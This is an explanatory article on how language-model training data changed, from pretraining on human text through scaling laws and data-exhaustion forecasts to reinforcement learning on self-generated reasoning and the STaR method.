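# From Human Text to Self-Generated Reasoning: How the Training Data of Language Models Changed

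## Two ways to train a language model, and the data each one uses

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates what text is likely to come next. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. Training sets the billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that the calculation depends on. Until about 2024, developers improved their models mainly by training them to predict more and more human-written text, and forecasters expected that text to run short. Developers then began to use a second method on a large scale. They give a model problems whose answers a computer can check, let it write long attempts, and adjust the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The two methods need different data, and in the second the model writes most of the training text itself.

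### The stages of training

A language model handles text in units called tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, estimates that an English token is about four characters, or about three-quarters of a word.

Training begins with pretraining, usually the largest stage. The model processes passages from an enormous collection of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The program adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. People don't have to label the data, because the next token in the text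 is the correct answer. The model also learns facts and skills this way, because predicting the next word of an encyclopedia entry takes some knowledge of the subject, and being able to do arithmetic makes it easier to predict the last line of a worked sum.

Most leading companies keep their training data secret, so open projects give the clearest view of the stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models from the first stage to the last. The largest has 375 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for any one token. The team pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words, of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in many languages. Some of this was synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes or rewrites. The team produced about 10 trillion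 tokens of synthetic data to pretrain the six models.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token: two to make the prediction and about four to work out how each parameter should change. By this rule, pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which was most of the model's training compute.

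Mid-training still trains the model to predict the next token, but on a smaller and more carefully selected body of text. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens, with more long documents, reasoning and code. It also added records of agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. During this stage, the team increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 512,000.

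Everything after that is post-training, which has two main parts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate chosen examples of good responses. It still learns by predicting the next token, but only the response counts towards the loss. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for post-training, uses 9.01 million examples with 44.5 billion tokens, of which 27 billion count towards the loss. The rest are users' messages, standing instructions and the output of tools, which the model reads but does not learn to produce.

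In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own attempts at a task instead of from example text. It makes several complete attempts at each task, called rollouts. Each rollout includes a reasoning trace, the text the model writes while it works on the problem. The attempts differ because the model draws each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it calculates. A grader scores every attempt, and the training program makes the tokens in better-scoring attempts more probable and those in worse ones less probable. The K2 Team had its largest model make between 8 and 128 attempts per task, depending on the subject.

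The order of the stages within post-training varies. *Rufus-Air* starts with SFT and then applies RL, while the K2 Team ran RL first and finished with a round of SFT to fill the remaining gaps. Token counts for two other open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, show that the proportions vary too. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects these counts from the developers' own reports.

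| Model | Pretraining tokens | Mid-training tokens | Post-training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion |
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion |
| K2-Horizon, largest model | 15.1 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 330 billion (SFT only) |

The post-training figure is between about 0.5 and 2 percent of the pretraining figure, but this comparison can make post-training look less important than it is. Token counts suit stages in which the text exists beforehand, and are a poor measure of reinforcement learning because most of its text is generated during training.

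### Documents and tasks

Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, writes that "pretraining consumes documents, while posttraining consumes tasks." A document here is anything that somebody has written down and others can copy. Hall, who writes for the open-model project Open Athena, lists as sources Wikipedia, published source code, Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, scientific papers posted online, and Project Gutenberg's out-of-copyright books. The organisation Common Crawl has also archived a sizable part of the web since 2007, and its collection is now about 10 petabytes. Nearly all of this material predates language models or was created for other reasons, so developers had to do the hard work of cleaning it but did not have to commission it.

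A task for reinforcement learning has more parts. Hall names four: a world in which the model acts, an intent, tools, and a grader that determines how well the result meets the intent. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, divide these parts slightly differently. They define a task as a prompt and a grader, and the environment as the actions the model can take and the files and software that determine what those actions do. To build a bug-fixing task, for instance, someone has to save a program as it was before the repair, provide tools to edit and run it, describe the bug, and write tests that pass only once the bug is fixed.

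Barber and Denain point out that most maths problems need no environment, because the model does not have to use tools. Training requires only a question and its known answer, which a short program can compare with the model's answer. The score from such a check is called a verifiable reward. Maths and code offer many verifiable rewards, and they were the first subjects in which developers used this kind of training widely.

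Hall's line needs one qualification, because SFT is part of post-training but its data is close to documents. The model imitates a finished text, just as it does in pretraining. A more exact distinction is between imitating a text and scoring an attempt. In practice, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees, a developer can fine-tune a model on a single good solution, whereas RL needs several attempts that differ enough in quality for the model to learn from comparing them.

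Because of that requirement, the same task may be too hard for one model, useful for the next, and too easy for the one after that. If every attempt at a task fails, or every attempt succeeds, the scores are all equal and the model learns nothing from them. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70 percent. The K2 Team filtered its reasoning problems by difficulty. Before RL began, it had the model try each problem eight times. It then threw out those that the model solved seven or eight times, removed faulty questions, and kept the 7,500 hardest of the rest.

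### One maths problem, used both ways

Suppose that a competition problem is 100 tokens long and that its answer is 12.

In pretraining, the problem is a very short document. The model makes 100 predictions, and the training program corrects each one slightly. If the web page includes a solution, the model gets a few hundred more tokens. The developer can train the model on the page again, but the text will be the same.

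In reinforcement learning, the same 100 tokens are a prompt. If the model attempts the problem 16 times and writes 8,000 tokens each time, it has 128,000 tokens to learn from, 1,280 times the length of the problem. The human contribution is still the 100 tokens and the answer, 12. The training program reinforces the attempts that end in 12, perhaps five of the 16. When the problem comes up again, the model will write another 128,000 tokens, and they will differ from the first set because the model has changed.

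*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes one of the first openly documented reasoning models, reports using 26,000 maths questions with an average length of 122 tokens, and 16 attempts per question. The questions therefore total about 3.2 million tokens. When DeepSeek tested the finished model on recent maths competitions, the model wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, with fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. At 8,000 tokens per attempt, one pass through the training questions would generate about 3.3 billion tokens. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the traces were shorter early in training and grew as it went on. DeepSeek had pretrained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about five million times as many as the maths questions contain.

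The 128,000 generated tokens are not a substitute for 128,000 tokens of human writing, however, because they come with less information from outside the model. In pretraining, the model gets a correct answer for every token it predicts. In the example above, the only outside information is 16 marks of right or wrong, and each mark applies to all 8,000 tokens of an attempt, including both useful steps and dead ends. Attempting maths problems also doesn't teach the model new facts about the world, such as who won an election.

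The method also needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and the model gets that ability from pretraining. DeepSeek says its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including written-out reasoning, and credits this data with the model's ability to produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Training on the 100 tokens is effective only because the model has already trained on trillions of others.

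### Two meanings of "process-based training"

People often describe the newer method as training on the process of reasoning instead of its results. This description can mean two things, and only one is generally true.

Early work on the subject already contains this ambiguity. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained models on grade-school maths problems. They called an approach outcome-based if it supervises only the final result, and process-based if it supervises each step of the reasoning. Process-based approaches included both fine-tuning on solutions that people had written out step by step, and rewarding a model for individual steps, using the judgements of human annotators who had marked where a solution first went wrong. The term therefore covered both what the training text contains and what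 earns the reward.

An attempt can contain errors and still reach the right answer. For the problem whose answer is 12, an attempt might make an arithmetic slip in its third line, correct it in the ninth and arrive at 12. An outcome reward gives this attempt full marks, while a process reward, which scores the individual steps, marks down the third line. If two errors cancel out and the attempt still arrives at 12, the outcome reward again gives full marks, and training makes both errors a little more likely.

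DeepSeek used outcome rewards for reasoning. A maths answer scored 1 if it matched the reference and 0 if it did not, and the model earned a separate reward for setting out its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps but gave up, partly because it is hard to define a step and to judge whether a given step is correct. Nearly two years later, the K2 Team still used much the same method, giving each whole attempt one final score, apart from small deductions in some subjects for malformed or repeated tool commands. Most reasoning training since 2024 is thus process-based only in the sense that the text records reasoning, because the reward depends on the outcome.

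This seems to be good news for the supply of data. Rewarding steps directly requires a person or a trusted program to judge thousands of lines of reasoning, while rewarding outcomes requires only a problem and a way to check the answer, because the model generates the reasoning. But developers still need a source of problems, answers and checks, and a pretrained model to attempt the problems. The remaining questions are how much human data this kind of training still needs and of what kind, who makes that data, and whether the capabilities of language models can keep growing on it now that the stock of human writing is no longer the only limit.

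## 2020 to 2024: why human text came to look like the limit

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers worked out how much text a model of a given size needs. Others then estimated how much usable text people have written and predicted when training would use it all. The first published date has passed, and the revised prediction is about 2028.

### How much text a model needs

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, text or compute. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and measured the loss on text kept out of training. Each curve was a power law, so multiplying the input by a fixed factor lowered the loss by a fixed percentage. Doubling the parameters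 lowered it by about 5 percent if there was enough text, and doubling the text lowered it by about 6 percent if the model was large enough. Developers can use these curves, known as scaling laws, to predict the loss of a large model after training many small ones.

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between a larger model and more text. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives the compute C:

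C = 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most additional compute should go into larger models. In their fit, the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.73, and the amount of training text only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model was 5.4 times as large but needed only 1.9 times the text. Even a million times the compute required only about 42 times the text. On those figures, running out of text was not a concern. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion, on the same number.

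Two years later, DeepMind overturned this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they chose nine levels of compute and trained models of different sizes at each. At each level, an intermediate size had the lowest loss, because smaller models could not capture enough of the patterns in the text and larger ones used up the compute before they had seen enough of it. As compute increased, the best model size and the amount of training text grew at almost the same rate, each roughly with the square root of compute. Two other methods gave similar answers.

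Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, following a schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less text look worse than it would have with a schedule matched to the length of the run.

The DeepMind team also fitted a formula to the final losses:

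L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little text. The fitted exponents α and β were nearly equal. If they are treated as equal, the loss for a fixed amount of compute is lowest when the second and third terms are the same size, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α), whatever the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this ratio and gets 20 for an exponent of 0.35 and B about 2.85 times A.

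To test the result, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text. On a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent.

The DeepMind team estimated that a model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times what OpenAI used. A model with a trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion would need 216 trillion. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is only a rule of thumb. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other teams confirmed that model size and training text should grow at roughly the same rate, but that one of them found a lower ratio to be best for higher-quality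 text.

### From compute to tokens

With 20 training tokens per parameter (D = 20N), the compute formula C = 6ND becomes C = 0.3D². A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 50 times the compute used to pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model, therefore needs about 18 trillion tokens and 0.9 trillion parameters. The amount of text grows with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute needs ten times the text. A developer following this rule would reach 300 trillion tokens, a common estimate of the usable supply, at about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

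Few developers follow the rule exactly, because it minimises only the cost of training. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them on far more text than the rule calls for, a practice called overtraining, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 per parameter, which is overtraining by a factor of ten. For a given amount of compute, overtraining by a factor of k multiplies the text needed by the square root of k.

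Sparse models complicate the calculation further. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a sparse one uses only a small selection of them. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and trained on 33 trillion tokens. That is 21 tokens per parameter counting all the parameters, or about 670 counting only the active ones, which determine the compute. By the 6ND rule, this training took about 10²⁵ FLOP. With the same compute, a dense model would need less than 6 trillion tokens according to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. They fitted that formula to dense models, so it does not give the best ratio for sparse ones, but the example shows how a developer can train on a very large corpus with modest compute.

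| How the developer trains | Tokens per active parameter | Text used at 10²⁶ FLOP | Compute at which text reaches 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, compute-optimal | 20 | 18 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ |
| Dense, overtrained 5 times | 100 | 41 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Sparse, at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio | about 670 | 106 trillion | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| Dense, overtrained 100 times | 2,000 | 183 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |

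The compute at which text runs out thus varies by a factor of 100, depending on what kind of model the developer wants.

### How much text there is

Researchers led by Pablo Villalobos at Epoch AI made the best-known estimate of the supply of human text. Their first version, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos et al., 2022), came out a few months after Chinchilla. It predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text around 2024, and in any case before 2026. A June 2024 revision used a different method and gave a later date.

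The 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) starts from an estimate that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages. A typical page in Common Crawl's archive has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives a total of about 440 trillion tokens. The team then ran a simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each figure and got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The interval is wide mainly because the page count could be anywhere between 100 billion and 1.2 trillion.

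They then adjusted for quality and repetition. Much of the web is spam, boilerplate or otherwise poor training material, and filtering experiments suggested that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of the text left after removing duplicates. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, which the team judged makes a corpus as useful as one three to five times its size. For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and multiplying by four gives about 400 trillion. In a summary of the revision (2024), Villalobos and colleagues put the adjusted stock at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

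The 300 trillion figure already includes the benefit of repetition, though people often quote it as the amount of good text in existence. Without repetition, the central figures imply between 50 and 200 trillion different tokens of usable text.

To project demand, the team used data on about 80 language models, whose training corpora had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens in 2024 would pass 400 trillion in less than four years. The team combined this trend with a second projection, which applies the 20-tokens rule to forecasts of compute and grows more slowly after 2030. They estimated an 80 percent chance that a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Such a run would take about 400 trillion tokens and 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Overtraining by a factor of 5 would move the date to 2027, and by a factor of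 100 to 2025.

The date projected in 2022 was earlier for two reasons. Villalobos and colleagues had assumed that about half of high-quality text comes from curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which limited the total to about 10 trillion tokens. Later work showed that carefully filtered web text can produce better models than curated collections. Since there is far more web text, this raised the estimate about fivefold. Experiments on training on repeated data then raised it by another factor of two to five.

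Even large errors in the estimated stock of text move the date only a little, because demand grows exponentially. For instance, the estimate leaves out private text. The team thinks social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens. Using all of it would raise serious privacy and legal problems and delay the crossing by only about a year and a half. Villalobos told Nicola Jones, for a December 2024 feature in *Nature*, that ten times as much data would add around three years.

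The team expected progress to continue after the text ran out. They calculated that enlarging models while holding the corpus at 300 trillion tokens would bring gains equivalent to about two more orders of magnitude of compute before levelling off. They also expected developers to find substitutes, such as synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient training. In 2022 they had estimated a roughly 20 percent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

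### What repetition buys

The case for repeating training text came mainly from one set of experiments. Most large models before 2023 were trained for only one epoch, which is one complete pass through the training text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure how much additional passes help. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on four passes through 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 percent higher than a model of the same size trained on one pass through 178 billion tokens.

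They expressed the results as the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. D′ then replaces D in the Chinchilla formula. Four passes through a corpus are worth 3.7 times its size in fresh text, and 16 passes are worth 10.5 times. The limit is 16 times, however many passes are made. After about 16 passes, further passes add very little.

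In this formula extra passes can become useless but never harmful. Real training can go wrong, and some of the team's own models got worse partway through a run with 44 epochs. This is overfitting: the model fits the particular text it has seen so closely that it gets worse at predicting new text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, proposed a formula that allows for it. They count every repeated token as if it were fresh, and then add a penalty:

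L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

The constant P measures how quickly a training method overfits. The penalty grows with each repetition and is larger for a large model trained on little text. A version with four constants in the penalty fits better still.

The change affects how a developer should use a fixed corpus. Muennighoff and colleagues had advised putting most additional compute into more passes, but Lovelace and colleagues found that beyond some point it is better to train a larger model for fewer passes. They tested this with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The older formula gave a model of 950 million parameters and seven passes, and the new one gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7, against 19.3 for the smaller one. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.) The earlier advice probably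 arose because Muennighoff and colleagues had taken constants from DeepMind's experiments that fitted their own models poorly. When the constants are fitted to the Muennighoff team's own runs, the two analyses agree.

Overfitting also depends on the training method. Lovelace and colleagues reduced the penalty by about 70 percent with much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that pulls parameters towards zero during training. The stronger decay made results worse when the model saw each token only once, so it helps only when text is scarce.

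*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, September 2026) found an explanation for much of the remaining disagreement. In all its main experiments, a token seen for the second time was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The value of later passes depended on the number of training tokens per parameter. At up to 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs. Larger models tolerated fewer passes when the corpus stayed the same size, but not when the corpus grew with the model.

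These results roughly support the multiplier of three to five that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. If repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones after five epochs of training a compute-optimal model, the four extra passes add the equivalent of twice the corpus, for a total of three times its size. For heavily overtrained models, ten epochs give about 5.5 times, slightly above that range. But Lovelace and colleagues fitted their formula to models with no more than a billion parameters, and the largest models in Chai and Xiong's study had about two billion. Today's largest models are hundreds of times larger.

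### Access to the web narrows

Text can also become unavailable while it is still online. Developers collect web pages with crawlers, programs that follow links and copy what they find. A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, or write terms of use that forbid training on the site's text.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits AI training data, measured how quickly owners were restricting the use of their text. The group, led by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied the best and most heavily used sources in three popular collections of web text. Jones reported in *Nature* that owners had restricted less than 3 percent of the tokens from these sources in 2023, and between 20 and 33 percent in 2024. The restrictions have spread since then. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth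 of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

These restrictions hardly change the forecast in terms of tokens. Even if developers lost a third of the whole stock, demand growing by a factor of 2.4 a year would reach the limit only about half a year sooner. The loss matters more for quality, because the restricted sites include many of the best sources, and for current information, because old copies lack recent news.

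It also affects some developers more than others. Large companies can pay for licences. Longpre expects academics to suffer most if courts require AI developers to compensate publishers. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft over this question in December 2023. The combined cases against the two companies were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance, which represents writers who want their work to circulate widely.

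### "Peak data"

By the end of 2024, the idea of a limit had spread well beyond forecasters. That December, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told an audience at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that compute keeps growing while data does not, because there is only one internet. He called data the fossil fuel of AI, said that the field had reached "peak data", and named agents, synthetic data and more computation at the time of answering as possible successors.

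Sutskever gave no estimate of the stock, and corpora kept growing for a while. The table shows the corpus sizes that some developers have reported. The figures for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 come from an overview of models in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). Those for the newest models come from *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, and from DeepSeek.

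| Model | Year | Pretraining tokens | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0.3 trillion | 1 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 5 times |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 52 times |
| Qwen2.5 | 2024 | 18 trillion | 60 times |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 trillion | 120 times |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | 32 to 33 trillion | about 110 times |

The Qwen team doubled its corpus between 2024 and 2025, partly by looking beyond ordinary web pages. It used a model to extract text from a large number of PDF-like documents, raised the number of languages from 29 to 119, and added synthetic data. So not all of the growth since 2024 is human writing. The American company Arcee trained its Trinity Large model on 17 trillion tokens, drawing on a collection for which a supplier had generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026).

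### The forecast in late 2026

The 2022 forecast was wrong. Developers did not exhaust high-quality text by 2025, mainly because there was much more of it than Villalobos and colleagues had assumed.

It is too early to judge the 2024 forecast, whose window runs to 2032, but published training corpora have so far grown more slowly than it projected. Growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens in 2024 would have reached about 86 trillion by 2026. The two newest corpora in the table are less than half that size, and DeepSeek's is slightly smaller than the one Alibaba reported a year earlier. Some leading companies do not publish their figures, so their corpora may be larger.

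A corpus of 33 trillion tokens is about a tenth of the adjusted stock of 300 trillion, but between a sixth and two-thirds of the 50 to 200 trillion different tokens of usable text. This second comparison is rough, because a corpus can contain synthetic text and repeated passages. It suggests that a developer could double the amount of human text once or twice, perhaps three times, before having to repeat text or lower its quality standards.

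Microsoft's work on MAI-Thinking-1, a model it released in June 2026, gives some idea of how much text there is to choose from. The company started with 1.2 trillion web pages and kept 794 billion after a first round of filtering, according to a technical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Those 794 billion pages are about three times the central estimate of Google's index, though within its range of uncertainty. Yet Microsoft ended up with only 30 trillion tokens, including books, code, news and academic papers as well as web pages. It kept 24.2 billion pages from Common Crawl, about a tenth of the more than 250 billion in the archive in 2024, although some of the pages it dropped were ones it already had from its own crawl.

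Some of the filtering is meant to remove machine-generated text, a purpose that hardly existed in 2020. Microsoft wanted to pretrain only on human writing, according to its model card, quoted in The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat*. It scored pages with a program that detects AI-generated text and excluded whole sites where such text was common. DeepSeek also filters out pages generated automatically in bulk. The web keeps growing, but developers who want human writing have to find and remove a rising share of the new pages.

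The shortage in 2026 is therefore mostly of good text. Lovelace and colleagues describe raw text as abundant and high-quality data as the bottleneck, and point to developers who filter aggressively and then train repeatedly on the best parts. The shortage is worst in specialised fields such as mathematics and code, where developers often have the compute to process orders of magnitude more text than is available.

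## 2021 to 2024: from human-written steps to solutions the model writes itself

Mathematical text is scarce, and much of it leaves out most of the working, which makes it less useful as training data. A textbook may print only the answers to its exercises, and a research paper presents the successful proof without the failed attempts. From 2021, researchers collected solutions in which people had written out the missing steps. They then found that models could write the steps themselves, and that checking the final answer was an easy way to choose which solutions to train on.

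### What ordinary text leaves out

A language model does about the same amount of calculation for every token. Suppose a web page gives a competition problem, followed directly by its answer, 12. To predict "12", the model has to solve the whole problem within the calculation for one token, so it mostly learns to guess. If the page also shows the working, each line follows from the earlier ones by a small step, and the model can learn those steps. When it later writes its own working, it can build on its earlier lines.

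Full worked solutions are a small part of mathematical writing. Google trained Minerva, a maths model from 2022, on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages containing formulas. For the experiments in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI collected a more selective set of 1.5 billion tokens. About 275 million of these were maths problems with their solutions, which is less than a thousandth of the text OpenAI used to train GPT-3. OpenAI filtered the set heavily, so this figure does not count all existing worked solutions.

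### Scratchpads, worked solutions and prompts

In 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained language models to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" before giving an answer. For addition, the scratchpad follows the method that children learn at school. To add 385 and 647, the model writes a line for 5 + 7, noting the 2 and carrying the 1, then a line for 8 + 4 + 1, and so on to 1,032. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that models trained this way made no mistakes on sums like those in their training data and also did well on unfamiliar ones. Models trained to give the sum directly made mistakes on the familiar sums and did not do well on the unfamiliar ones. A short program can produce any number of scratchpads for addition because the method is already known, but for most problems somebody has to write the steps.

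Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI collected such steps in GSM8K, also in 2021. It contains 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems in grade-school maths. Each problem takes two to eight calculation steps and comes with a human-written solution. At 150 tokens per solution, the training solutions would total only about 1.1 million tokens.

Cobbe and colleagues also trained verifiers, models that estimate whether a solution is correct. To produce the training data, a model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a program labelled each one by comparing its final answer with the known answer. One human-written problem could therefore yield any number of labelled solutions. For a new problem, the model again wrote many solutions, and the verifier picked the one it rated highest.

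In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues found that a large model often needs no extra training to write out its steps. In their method, chain-of-thought prompting, the user puts a few worked examples before a new question, and the model continues in the same style. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues then got models to reason step by step with a simple instruction and no examples.

Prompting can only draw on abilities the model already has. Zelikman and colleagues tried it on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five possible answers each, examples with reasoning raised GPT-J's score from 20.9 percent, about what guessing would give, to 36.6 percent. Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, reached 55.6 percent with similar prompts. On GSM8K, GPT-J's score rose only from 3.0 to 3.1 percent.

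### STaR: training a model on its own solutions

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, turns a few worked examples into a large training set. It needs a pretrained model, thousands of questions with known answers, and about ten examples with a rationale, meaning the written reasoning that leads to the answer. It then runs a loop:

1. The model answers every question, with the worked examples in its prompt, and writes a rationale before each answer.
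2. A program keeps the rationales that end in the right answer.
3. The model retries each question it got wrong, this time with the right answer in the prompt as a hint. The program keeps the rationales that now reach that answer and removes the hint, as if the model had solved the question unaided.
4. The developer fine-tunes the original pretrained model on all the rationales kept.
5. The fine-tuned model returns to step 1, and the loop continues until its score stops rising.

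Without the hints, the model learns nothing from the questions it fails, and the loop eventually stalls. In an experiment on addition, GPT-J at first solved fewer than 1 percent of two-digit sums, even with examples in its prompt. One round with hints raised this to 32 percent. Without hints, it had to become good at sums of one length before it made progress on the next length. After 16 rounds, GPT-J solved 89.5 percent of sums with up to five digits, compared with 76.3 percent for a model trained on 10,000 sums without intermediate steps.

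| Model and method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, examples without reasoning | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| GPT-J, examples with reasoning | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| GPT-J, STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| GPT-J, STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on answers only | 73.0% | not reported |

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J nearly matched GPT-3, a model about 30 times as large. GPT-J's final training set covered 86.7 percent of the 9,741 training questions, so ten worked examples had grown to about 8,400. The model improved on GSM8K but remained weak, and hints added only 0.5 percent of the problems to the training set. The starting model also has to succeed sometimes. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the loop even on addition.

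STaR is close to reinforcement learning, and Zelikman and colleagues derive the connection. For a question x, the model writes a rationale r and an answer ŷ, and the reward is 1 if ŷ equals the known answer y and 0 otherwise. The direction in which to change the parameters to raise the expected reward is then

∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r | x) ]

The sum runs over the questions, and E is the average over the model's possible attempts. The last factor is the change that would make the attempt more probable. The factor 1(ŷ = y) is zero for every wrong answer, which removes those attempts from the sum, as the filter in step 2 does. STaR simplifies the calculation by using one attempt per question, with almost no randomness, and training on each batch of solutions several times.

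### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The filter checks only the answer, so it lets through bad reasoning that reaches the correct answer by chance. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 30 percent of five-choice questions and guesses on the rest. It will guess right on another 14 percent, so nearly a third of the rationales that pass the filter will come from guesses. With two choices, more than half will. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave open how to filter out bad reasoning in such cases.

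Some of GPT-J's rationales for CommonsenseQA stated that the answer must have a certain property and that the chosen option had it, without explaining why. The team tried sampling more attempts with more randomness instead of giving hints, but this more often produced right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. On addition, the scratchpads became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

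Human-written reasoning is not always better, though. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales for questions that the model had answered correctly. The workers were 74 percent more likely to prefer STaR's rationales to ones that people had written for an earlier dataset. The team concluded that it is hard to get people to write good rationales, not that the model reasoned as well as people do.

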